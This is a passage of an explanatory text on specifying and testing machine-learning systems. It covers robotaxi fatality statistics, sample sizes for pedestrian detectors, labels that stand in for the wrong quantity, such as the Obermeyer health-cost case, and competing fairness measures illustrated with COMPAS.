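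The same record provides much less evidence about deaths, and Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, neither directly caused by Waymo. The Argument's reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, describes both. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him.

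People who agree on these facts still disagree about the death rate. One researcher in Zipper's article divides the miles by the two crashes and concludes that Waymo does worse than American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. The Argument objects that this compares crashes with deaths. Several vehicles are often involved in one death, so a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, and by that measure Waymo does slightly better. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo about 0.47 deaths. Two crashes are too few to settle the question by any of these methods, because two in 127 million miles is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between one per 18 million miles and one per 520 million.

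The Argument recommends judging by more common outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments. This makes sense for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, because cars that rarely injure anyone will probably kill fewer people too. But that inference depends on about the same share of injury crashes being fatal as with human drivers. An engineer interviewed by Zipper suspects that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier because passengers may not wear seat belts, although Waymo requires them. A specification could sensibly set its limit on injuries if it states this assumption.

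The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and The Argument gives a more recent figure of 1.26. With that figure, 238 million death-free miles would be enough. The same fleet, with 250 million such miles, would fail against the 2013 rate but pass against the newer one.

None of this evidence existed when someone had to decide whether to let the cars onto public roads. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and its total was only 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the record comes from the first half of 2026. Passengers and other road users were exposed to whatever risk the cars posed while the company collected the miles.

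### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes independent examples, and video frames are not independent. Suppose a test uses 3,000 frames that show 100 pedestrians for 30 frames each. If a detector either finds a person in all 30 frames or misses them in all 30, the test really has 100 examples, and a clean result supports a limit of only about 3%. A common approximation for cases in between is

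effective number of examples = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of frames per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same person. A correlation of 0.5 leaves about 194 effective examples, which support a limit of about 1.5%. Counting people instead of frames avoids most of this problem, but people on the same street on the same evening still share the same light and weather.

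The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points this out while agreeing with RAND's conclusion. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calls it wildly favourable to assume that software updates never introduce a defect. In Zipper's article, he suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, because separating them by release would leave too few miles for each.

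A company that reset its count after every major update might never have enough evidence about deaths, because at Waymo's pace in early 2026, a single version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. But pooling miles across versions can hide a bad release among years of good ones. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Zipper reports that one expert suggested a faulty update was the cause. Waymo did not directly address that suggestion.

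Retesting takes much less effort for a component, since engineers can run each new version on the same stored images. But repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that each miss exactly one pedestrian in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of missing none of 2,995 examples, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the engineers also study the misses and add similar pictures to the training data, the test gradually stops measuring performance on new images.

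A larger sample cannot make up for conditions that are missing from the data. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* (2023), reviewed eight pedestrian data sets published between 2010 and 2020. Three included rain, but none was described as including snow or fog. Three included pedestrians at night, but did not record whether the headlights were on low or high beam. Hsu relied on the papers describing the data sets and did not inspect the images, so the data sets may include snowy images that the papers don't mention. The review does not cover data sets published after 2020.

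Suppose it snows during 2% of driving and a detector misses half of the pedestrians in snow. It then misses at least one pedestrian in 100 overall, ten times the limit in the example. The detector could still pass a test of 2,995 pedestrians, or of three million, if none of the pictures showed snow.

Hsu also reports track tests of 11 cars from the 2020 model year, which show how much one condition can matter. One car warned its driver about a pedestrian dummy in 18 of 19 daytime runs, but in none of 11 runs at night with low beams. The tests were small, with between 4 and 12 runs for each combination of car, light and type of movement. That is enough to reveal a failure as large as this one, but it can't show that a car meets a low limit on failures. Even a car that warned its driver in all of ten runs could have a true failure rate of up to 26%.

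### Simulation as a source of rare cases

Simulation can produce thousands of cases in which a child runs out from behind a bus in heavy snow. It can also recreate real events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

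The 82% is more informative, since a car that obeys speed limits and traffic lights will avoid causing many of the crashes that people cause. But all of these scenes began with a human failure, so they cannot include a crash that only the software would cause, such as one in which it misreads an object that any driver would recognise.

More simulated runs reduce chance error but not the simulator's own errors. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the share of cases that succeed in simulation but fail in reality. If a team wants to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 and allows half of that for such mismatches, it must show that they occur in fewer than one case in 2,000. That takes about 5,990 real scenes without such a mismatch, twice as many as testing the detector directly would take.

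The effort may still be worthwhile if the team can use the simulator for many later versions, provided that the simulator's errors stay as rare when the model changes. Simulation is also useful for finding failures, which engineers can then try to reproduce on a test track. It provides much weaker evidence that no failures remain, especially for events that hardly anyone has recorded.

### Targeted collection and weaker claims

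A team can also look for real examples of the rare case. If the requirement concerns wheelchair users, 2,995 deliberately collected examples replace 299,500 random ones. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes a systematic way to do this. Engineers measure which combinations of conditions the test data lack, add examples, and check whether the measured performance drops. A drop means the new examples have exposed a weakness. Performance fell when Sahu and Carlan applied the method to a stop-sign recogniser and to a program that finds railway tracks.

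Their coverage measure can also produce absurd combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so someone has to judge which are likely. For untested inputs, Sahu and Carlan recommend monitors that detect unfamiliar data while the system runs.

A test set full of difficult cases no longer gives the failure rate in use. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in snow and 0.05% otherwise. In a test set that is half snow, it misses about 2%. On roads where only 1% of pedestrians appear in snow, the rate is

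0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.09%

which is just within the limit of one in 1,000. The tester therefore needs to know how common each condition is in use, and the requirement needs a separate limit for snow if missing one pedestrian in 25 there is unacceptable.

When neither simulation nor targeted collection produces enough evidence, the parties can make a weaker claim. With 299 examples from dry days and no misses, a supplier can claim fewer than one miss in 100 on dry days. This claim is honest and checkable, but it isn't enough to justify letting a car drive itself. Restricting the operating context to dry days helps only if something prevents the car from driving in snow. Several of the owner's manuals that Hsu examined list snow as a limitation of the pedestrian warning, so drivers must remember this when it starts snowing.

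Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, to address the uncertainty that remains at release. A regulator could begin with a small fleet and a limit on injuries, and allow more cars as the miles accumulate. Starting small would also expose fewer people if the system turned out to be worse than expected. But this approach depends on data that companies do not have to provide. IIHS points out that US rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo, of the companies it examined, published enough to calculate a crash rate.

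## How biased data replace the intended requirement

A larger sample makes a measured rate more precise, but it doesn't help if the data record something other than what the requirement is about. Training fits a model to its labels, not to the written requirement, so the model learns to reproduce the labels even where they differ from the requirement.

Data bias is a systematic difference between what the data record and the situation or quantity that the system is meant to deal with. For a flexible model with plenty of examples, training typically gives

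output for *x* ≈ average label of the collected examples that look like *x*

while the requirement is about

correct output for *x* = average true value of the cases in use that look like *x*

If the collected examples are unlike the cases in use, or if their labels are not the true values, the average label in the examples differs from the average true value in use. Collecting more examples in the same way only brings the system's output closer to the average label in the examples.

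Test data collected in the same way do not reveal the difference and can favour the worse model. Suppose a hospital wants to find the 100 of its 1,000 patients who most need extra care, but its records label the 100 most expensive patients instead. Only 60 patients belong to both groups. A model that reproduces the records perfectly scores 100% in the test but finds only 60 of the patients in need. A model that finds all 100 disagrees with the records about 80 patients, so its measured accuracy is 92%. Only the first model meets a requirement of "at least 95% accuracy".

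### Who is in the data

A team that drives around a city and labels everyone its camera sees will probably collect few children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) points out that children under 15 made up 18% of the French population in 2018 and are often in school during working hours. The 24 best-performing detectors in that study all missed children more often than adults.

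Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight widely studied detectors on four sets of street images. The images had no age labels, so two people labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third helped settle disagreements. The labels covered 19,524 adults but only 591 children. The table shows the share of each group that the detectors missed, as reported in a later version of the paper.

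| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight detectors | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Average by day | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Average at night | 37.72% | 63.20% |
| Cascade R-CNN (missed the fewest adults) | 5.12% | 26.57% |
| PRNet (missed the most adults) | 44.69% | 61.25% |

The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. The night figures are less certain because they are based on only 71 children, so a single detector's rate could be off by about 11 percentage points either way.

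The overall miss rate barely reflects how often detectors miss children. Children are 2.9% of the labelled pedestrians, so if the detectors had missed every child, the average overall rate would have risen only from about 24.3% to 26.0%.

Adding more children to the training data may not close the gap. According to both studies, children look smaller in the image and detectors do badly on small figures. Face detection provides stronger evidence that the training sample matters. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 images and left out one ethnic group at a time during training. Detection was worst for Black people's faces, and leaving them out widened the gaps between groups more than leaving out any other group. Whatever the cause, the requirement for a car should set a maximum miss rate for children at a given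 distance. A limit set at a given height in pixels would allow the detector to miss more children than adults at the same distance, because children look smaller.

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, whose title featured its skin-tone result, reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. The later version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, has the same number of labelled pedestrians but reports an average difference of 0.44 points, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often. A specification based on the first figure would have targeted the wrong group.

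*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer and much larger test, with 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, but it compares poses rather than ages. Detectors more often missed people with their legs together and people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. The results also show that a miss rate means little without the confidence threshold, the score a detection needs before it counts. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7% of pedestrians when every detection counted and 61% when the threshold was 0.75.

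All of these detectors are research models, so the rates do not measure how often a car on sale today misses a child. They do show that a carmaker would have to calculate the miss rate for children separately to find out.

### Labels, past decisions and incentives

A well-chosen sample still needs labels, and one researcher Vogelsang and Borg interviewed thought data labelled by people were almost certainly biased. In Project Sidewalk, for example, auditors mark barriers on pavements and rate their severity. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) reports that when two auditors rated the same barrier, their ratings correlated at only 0.11 to 0.44, depending on the type of barrier.

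Random differences between auditors' ratings largely average out over many examples, but a bias shared by most auditors does not. If most auditors could walk and underrated how serious an obstacle a kerb is for wheelchair users, a model would learn that error, and testing it against labels from the same auditors would not reveal it.

Labels can also be wrong when labellers agree. *PMMA* (2026) introduced more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, because few data sets distinguish these people from other pedestrians. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) used some of these images to test whether models can tell powered wheelchairs from manual ones. The researchers later removed 75 test images labelled "powered" because the data set's description called the wheelchairs self-propelled, meaning manual. Yet when two people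 labelled 102 images as a check, they agreed closely (kappa 0.86).

Training labels are sometimes past decisions. A model trained on a company's hiring records learns which people the company hired, and they may not be the people it should have hired. Hiding the applicants' gender does not solve this. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi et al., 2025) notes that Amazon's recruiting system still marked women down because it recognised patterns in their writing style.

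Past decisions also affect which outcomes anyone can record. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If it always refused people with temporary jobs, a model trained on its borrowers will base its predictions for them entirely on data about other people, and a test on borrowers left out of the training data will not include them either.

Finally, people may enter false data because the records affect them. The car specialist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed described cases in which staff reported training data that their organisation also used to monitor and control them. The staff entered whatever satisfied the incentive scheme. The model seemed to perform well during development, but its results were useless in operation.

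The interview gives no figures, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Technicians get a bonus for repairs that take less than 30 minutes. They record 95% of their repairs as under 30 minutes, although only 40% are. A model that always predicts "under 30 minutes" matches 95% of the records in both the training and test data. A dispatcher who uses it to plan the day will underestimate how long 60% of the repairs take. Independently timing 50 repairs before training the model would have exposed the problem.

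### Medical cost as a label for medical need

A well-documented case of a wrong label comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to select patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores. The score's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, but its label was the total cost of their care.

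Outsiders can rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs and scores. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, along with the patients' later health and costs, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

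Testing the algorithm's score against recorded costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because the score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. The algorithm never received the patients' race, so an instruction to ignore race would have changed nothing.

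This requirement would have exposed the fault:

- Among patients with the same risk score, the average number of active chronic conditions shall not differ between Black and White patients by more than 0.2.

The limit of 0.2 is only an example, but the actual difference at the threshold was 1.0. The requirement uses one of several competing definitions of fairness, but it suits a programme meant for the sickest patients. To check it, a tester needs to know the patients' race, even though the model does not use it, and needs a measure of health that does not come from bills. The number of conditions is not a perfect measure either, because doctors can record only what they have diagnosed. If Black patients get less care, some of their illnesses may be missing from the records, and the true gap may be larger.

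In the study's best-known result, a correction would raise the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation never admitted sicker White patients from below the threshold, and it used health data that nobody has when calculating a score. The 46.5% therefore measures the disparity rather than predicting what a better model would achieve.

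For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
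| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model became better at finding sick patients, which was the programme's purpose, although it became somewhat worse at finding expensive ones.

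The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the company and the researchers were still working to deploy an improved version.

Doctors could consider a patient's full record before enrolment, but this corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

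There were reasons to use cost as the label. The programmes are partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Cost is also easy to get from insurance claims, while health has no single measure. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits before a product reaches patients. Such an audit helps only if it compares the score with health, because this product would have passed an audit that compared predicted cost with actual cost.

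### Damaging data on purpose

Requirements engineers usually look for faults in a specification by reading it and marking what is ambiguous or missing. Challa, Niu and Johnson (2020), in *Faulty Requirements Made Valuable*, argue that this method does not work on data. A row of sensor readings such as "0.07, 0.70, 545.21" has no wording that two readers could interpret differently. Whether the readings are good enough depends on what the model does with them, so Challa and colleagues want to test the data and the model together.

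They take five attributes of data quality from the international standard ISO/IEC 25012:

- Accuracy means that the values are true. A city temperature of 86 °C was probably 86 °F.
- Completeness means that no expected values are missing, including labels.
- Consistency means that the data do not contradict each other.
- Credibility means that users can believe the data and their stated origin.
- Currentness means that the data are the right age. Pictures of landline phones alone are out of date for a phone recogniser.

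They test these with metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as expected. This is useful when nobody knows the right output. The invariants for pedestrian detectors are a special case, in which the output should not change. Challa and colleagues instead damage the data and expect the model to get worse. For example, if a tester relabels some pictures of phones as "not phone" and retrains the recogniser, its accuracy should fall.

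They tried the idea with the sewer district of Greater Cincinnati, where some pipes carry both rainwater and sewage and overflow into rivers after heavy rain. A neural network learned from 5,000 sets of sensor readings at one overflow site to predict the next flow, velocity and water level. The researchers then replaced every flow value in the test data with

new flow = (2 × previous flow + current flow) ÷ 3

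and left the velocity and level unchanged. This altered the data's stationarity, the degree to which statistical properties such as the mean stay the same over time, which they treat as a form of consistency. In 90 tests with 300 time steps each and 45 tests with 600 each, the prediction error tended to rise as stationarity fell.

The result is plausible but modest. The largest rise in error was about 150 in the shorter tests and 309 in the longer ones, which Challa and colleagues attribute to scale. But they sum the errors over each test, so twice as many time steps would produce about twice the total anyway. They also found that a network trained on four months of recent data reacted more steadily than one trained on two months of older data. Both the amount and the age of the data differed, so it is unclear which mattered. They call their findings preliminary.

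Such tests could give the sewer district a useful requirement, such as a limit on how much the error may grow when a flow sensor lags. But they do not detect bias that was already in the data. If a tester scrambled some of the hospital's cost records, a model trained on them would predict cost less well, as expected, and the test would pass without revealing that cost was the wrong label.

Reading is also more useful for finding bad labels than Challa and colleagues allow. A clinician who read the definition of the label column would have seen that it contained dollars, even though nobody can find a biased label by reading 50,000 rows of numbers. Someone comparing labels with a written description could also find the 75 misdescribed wheelchairs.

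### Requirements on where data come from

Vogelsang and Borg recommend that requirements engineers specify how people collect the data and question where the data come from. Applied to the cases above, such requirements could look like this:

| Fault | Requirement on the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few children | The test data shall contain enough children to check the miss rate set for children | Count the children (at least 299 for a limit of 1%) |
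| Cost in place of need | The label shall measure health, not spending | Ask clinicians what could change the label while a patient's health stays the same |
| False entries | Nobody shall use the records to assess the staff who enter them | Read the bonus rules and measure a sample independently |
| Missing outcomes | The data shall include applicants whom the old rules would have refused | Apply the old rules to the data and count the refusals |

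These requirements are short, and a team can check them before training. But they are hard to think of, because each depends on knowing how the data were produced. A team that builds on a supplier's pre-trained model may have no way to find this out.

Goal models are one attempt to make this more systematic. A goal model is a diagram that breaks a general goal into smaller goals and tasks and shows how much each contributes. Yamani and colleagues built one for people with little machine learning experience. It covers the quantity, quality, management and ethics of data. Users adjust it to their problem with two flowcharts, then score a data set from 0 to 100. The suggested pass mark is 70.

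One of their two examples is a project to diagnose anaemia from videos of fingertips. The team planned to record 100 people but recorded only 80, with too few men, people with fair skin and people with moderate or severe anaemia. Even after the team removed some healthy participants, the ratio of the four classes was 3:5:12:40. The project stopped because the model missed too many cases and was inaccurate for people with fair skin. A requirement on size alone would not have prevented this, since the model's rule of thumb is only ten examples per class, or 40 people.

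The other example is a forecast of sunlight for solar farms. Two years of data, the recommended minimum, were enough in one city but not in another, Najran, because several months of data were missing there and the rainfall had been unusual.

The scores matched what had happened in both examples, but Yamani and colleagues calculated them after the projects had ended. A fairer test would be to score data sets before training models on them. Some of the thresholds also come from practitioners' rules of thumb, and the researchers say the model does not replace legal or domain experts.

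The hospital's cost data would probably have scored well against the goal model because they were plentiful, recent, accurate and from an authoritative source. The goal model includes a goal that data be free from discrimination, but it suggests removing sensitive demographic fields or marking them as protected. The algorithm already excluded race, and removing it from the test data as well would have made the disparity impossible to measure. The goal model has no goal that the label should mean the same thing as the requirement.

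Longer lists of attributes have the same gap. In *Identifying and managing data quality requirements*, Pradhan, Heyn and Knauss (2023) worked with a Swedish supplier of driver-assistance systems to compile a framework of 27 data-quality problems, 82 attributes and 30 metrics. One metric is the share of records with a correct label. If "correct" means that the amount matches the bill, the cost data would score close to 100%. They evaluated the framework by asking for opinions in interviews, surveys of six and four people, and a focus group of five, which does not show whether it leads to better systems.

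The car specialist who described the incentive scheme also said that specifying data "won't help", but his own example is a good argument against that claim. He blamed the false entries on the organisation's use of the data for another purpose, and a rule against such use is a requirement on the data. However, the rule would have had to be in place before the staff entered anything, and he was talking about data that already exist.

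Even then, a requirement can change which recorded quantity is used as the label. The hospital already had its patients' diagnoses, so switching the label from cost to chronic conditions required no new data. The bank has no recorded alternative for the applicants it refused. To learn whether they would repay, it has to lend to some of them, which is risky even if a requirement calls for it.

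## Fairness, representativeness and explainability as requirements with competing measures

Even with sound labels, an employer or a bank may want to be sure that its system treats groups of people fairly. "The system shall be fair" is not yet a requirement, because a tester can't tell from it which groups to compare (such as men with women, or older with younger applicants), which results to compare, or how large a difference is acceptable.

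Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, describes a dispute in which the two sides judged fairness by different measures. In France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the adverts did not target either sex. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator both ruled in 2025 that Facebook delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French ruling and argued that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advert. The complaint was based on who saw the adverts, while Meta based its defence on how interested those people were. An engineer told only to make the system fair could have designed it to meet either measure.

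### Three ways to compare two groups

Suppose a tool screens CVs from 100 candidates with blue shoes and 100 with red shoes. Of these, 50 blue-shoe and 20 red-shoe candidates are qualified, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. The example is Napolitano's, and three common definitions of fairness apply to it:

- Equal selection rates (demographic or statistical parity): the tool recommends the same share of each group.
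- Equal error rates: the tool misses the same share of the qualified people in each group, and wrongly recommends the same share of the unqualified ones.
- Equal precision (predictive parity): a recommended candidate is equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

The table shows what each definition could mean in practice. Napolitano suggests three of the figures: 30 recommendations per group, 80% of qualified people found and 10% of unqualified people recommended. The other figures follow from these or are added for comparison.

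| What the tool equalises | Shoes | Recommended | Qualified among them | Qualified people missed | Unqualified people recommended | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Blue | 30 | 30 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| | Red | 30 | 20 | 0% | 12.5% | 67% |
| Error rates | Blue | 45 | 40 | 20% | 10% | 89% |
| | Red | 24 | 16 | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Precision and miss rates | Blue | 50 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
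| | Red | 20 | 16 | 20% | 5% | 80% |

The tool with equal selection rates makes the best choices possible under that rule, but it still passes over 20 qualified blue-shoe candidates. It also recommends ten unqualified red-shoe candidates, because only 20 in that group are qualified. With equal error rates, one in three recommended red-shoe candidates is unqualified, compared with one in nine recommended blue-shoe candidates. An employer who notices this may start to distrust recommendations of red-shoe candidates. With equal precision and miss rates, an unqualified blue-shoe candidate is four times as likely to get a recommendation as an unqualified red-shoe candidate.

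Napolitano concludes that people have to choose one definition of fairness. This is slightly too strict, because a tool can equalise both precision and miss rates, though it can't equalise every fairness measure at once.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with one equation, which holds within each group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

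- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom the tool recommends.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, another name for precision.
- FNR is the false-negative rate, or miss rate, the share of qualified people whom the tool overlooks.

The equation is the earlier formula for precision, solved for the share of people outside the group whom a model wrongly picks. With a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the false-positive rates must be

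blue shoes: 0.5/0.5 · 0.2/0.8 · 0.8 = 20%

red shoes: 0.2/0.8 · 0.2/0.8 · 0.8 = 5%

Counting people gives the same result. At 80% precision, the tool selects 40 qualified blue-shoe candidates along with 10 of the 50 unqualified ones. It selects 16 qualified red-shoe candidates along with 4 of the 80 unqualified ones.

A better algorithm cannot avoid this while its precision and miss rate stay the same, and can only shift the inequality to another measure. To reduce the false-positive rate for blue shoes to 5% at the same precision, the tool would have to find only ten of the 50 qualified blue-shoe candidates and miss the other 40. The conflict between error rates and precision disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. But even a perfect tool would recommend 50% of one group and 20% of the other, so it would fail a requirement for equal selection rates.

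Chouldechova derived the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. The data cover 6,150 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida, and 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap. A large gap remains even at the higher "high-risk"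 threshold that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

### Harm, tolerances and disputed base rates

One way to choose a measure is to ask which mistake harms the people affected. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and all others the minimum. For defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × difference in false-positive rates

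If the penalties differ by 12 months and the false-positive rates are 20% and 5%, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve 1.8 months longer on average than their counterparts in the second. This is a good reason to require equal false-positive rates in sentencing. But US federal courts use another risk score, the PCRA, to decide who gets support after a conviction. People who need that support lose out when their score is too low, so equal false-negative rates matter more. The same is true for qualified job applicants and patients who need extra care.

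Considering harm doesn't always settle which measure to use, because different errors may harm different people. A false alarm in sentencing harms the defendant, while a miss may harm a future victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whose harm counts, and a data scientist should not have to decide that alone.

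The parties can also allow a tolerance, such as differences of up to five percentage points in precision, miss rate and false-positive rate. The tool with 80% precision would fail, because its false-positive rates are 15 points apart. A tool with 95% precision and a 5% miss rate in both groups would pass, because its false-positive rates are 5% and 1.25%. Better accuracy makes the conflict smaller in percentage points, but unqualified blue-shoe candidates are still four times as likely to get a recommendation as unqualified candidates in the other group. The parties therefore have to specify whether the tolerance limits the difference or the ratio.

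Checking a tolerance also requires enough test data. If false-positive rates are near 20%, a measured gap of zero among the 200 candidates would be compatible with a true gap of about 12 points. Showing that the gap is under five points would take about 350 unqualified people in each group, even if the measured gap were zero.

Finally, someone may question the base rates. Suppose 40 red-shoe candidates are qualified, but past recruiters recorded only 20 of them as qualified. The tool with equal precision finds 16 of those 20. If it recommends the other 20 as rarely as it recommends unqualified people, it finds one of them. It then misses 23 of 40, or 57.5%. The miss rate calculated from the records is only 20%, and no other fairness measure calculated from them would reveal the problem either.

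The objection is serious for reoffending too, because records contain only the offences that the authorities learned about. It does not refute Chouldechova's equation, which holds for any outcome, however it is recorded. Anyone who disputes a base rate also needs independent evidence of the true one, because without it they could excuse almost any result. A fairness requirement therefore has to name the outcome as well as the measure. For example, the hospital's risk score predicted cost about equally reliably for Black and White patients, but it did not predict illness equally reliably.

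### Checking groups that nobody recorded

Vogelsang and Borg propose "freedom from discrimination" as a new quality requirement, which they define as using only "logics of discrimination that are societally and legally accepted". A tester cannot check this definition as it stands, but they usefully add that the requirements engineer must identify the protected characteristics, which the system must not use to treat people differently. Which characteristics are protected depends on the application. One of their interviewees noted that sex and race may be essential to a medical system, although using them to filter job candidates is illegal.

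They give data scientists the options of removing protected characteristics from the training data or examining which features the trained model relies on. Neither is enough, because a model can pick up gender from writing style, as Amazon's recruiting system did, and a list of important features will then show writing style rather than gender. To compare groups, a tester needs to know who belongs to each one, as with the hospital's risk score.

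In Europe, people testing a system for fairness often don't know which groups its subjects belong to. The General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of "special category data" by default, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining special category data*. These data include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. An employer may therefore have no lawful record of its applicants' ethnicity.

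The EU has recently relaxed the ban for bias checks. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, organisations that develop or use AI systems may exceptionally process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. Data protection authorities had asked for a narrow scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review, and the conditions are strict:

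- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse, pseudonymises the data and controls who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions protect applicants but make repeated testing harder. A developer who has corrected a bias and deleted the data cannot run the same test on next year's version. The ban on access by other parties also makes it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the calculation.

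Permission to process data does not make the data exist. Applicants may refuse to state their ethnicity, and those who do state it may differ from the rest. A tester could guess it from names or addresses, but the guess may itself count as special category data, and wrong guesses hide differences. Suppose two groups are equally large and the guess is wrong for 20% of each, regardless of how the tool treats them. A true gap of 15 points then looks like one of only 9:

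15 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 9

A tool with this gap would pass a test that allows ten points.

### Three meanings of "representative"

"The training data shall be representative" is as incomplete as "the system shall be fair". It may mean that the data match the population's mix of people, cover every relevant condition, or contain enough cases from each group to test that group separately.

The COMPAS data show how much these meanings differ. They include six racial groups, but 85% of the people are Black or White, which leaves roughly 1,100 people in the other four groups, or about 270 per group on average. Suppose a project wants the 350 people per group from the tolerance example, counting only people who did not reoffend. If half of each group reoffends, the project needs 700 defendants from each group.

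| Meaning | What it demands | Do the Broward County data meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the population | 85% of the people from two groups | Yes for that county at that time, but not necessarily elsewhere |
| Every condition covered | At least one person in each of 36 combinations of six racial groups, two sexes and three age bands | Only if the rarest combinations occur |
| Enough cases per group | 700 people from each group, or 4,200 in total | No, the four smaller groups average about 270 |

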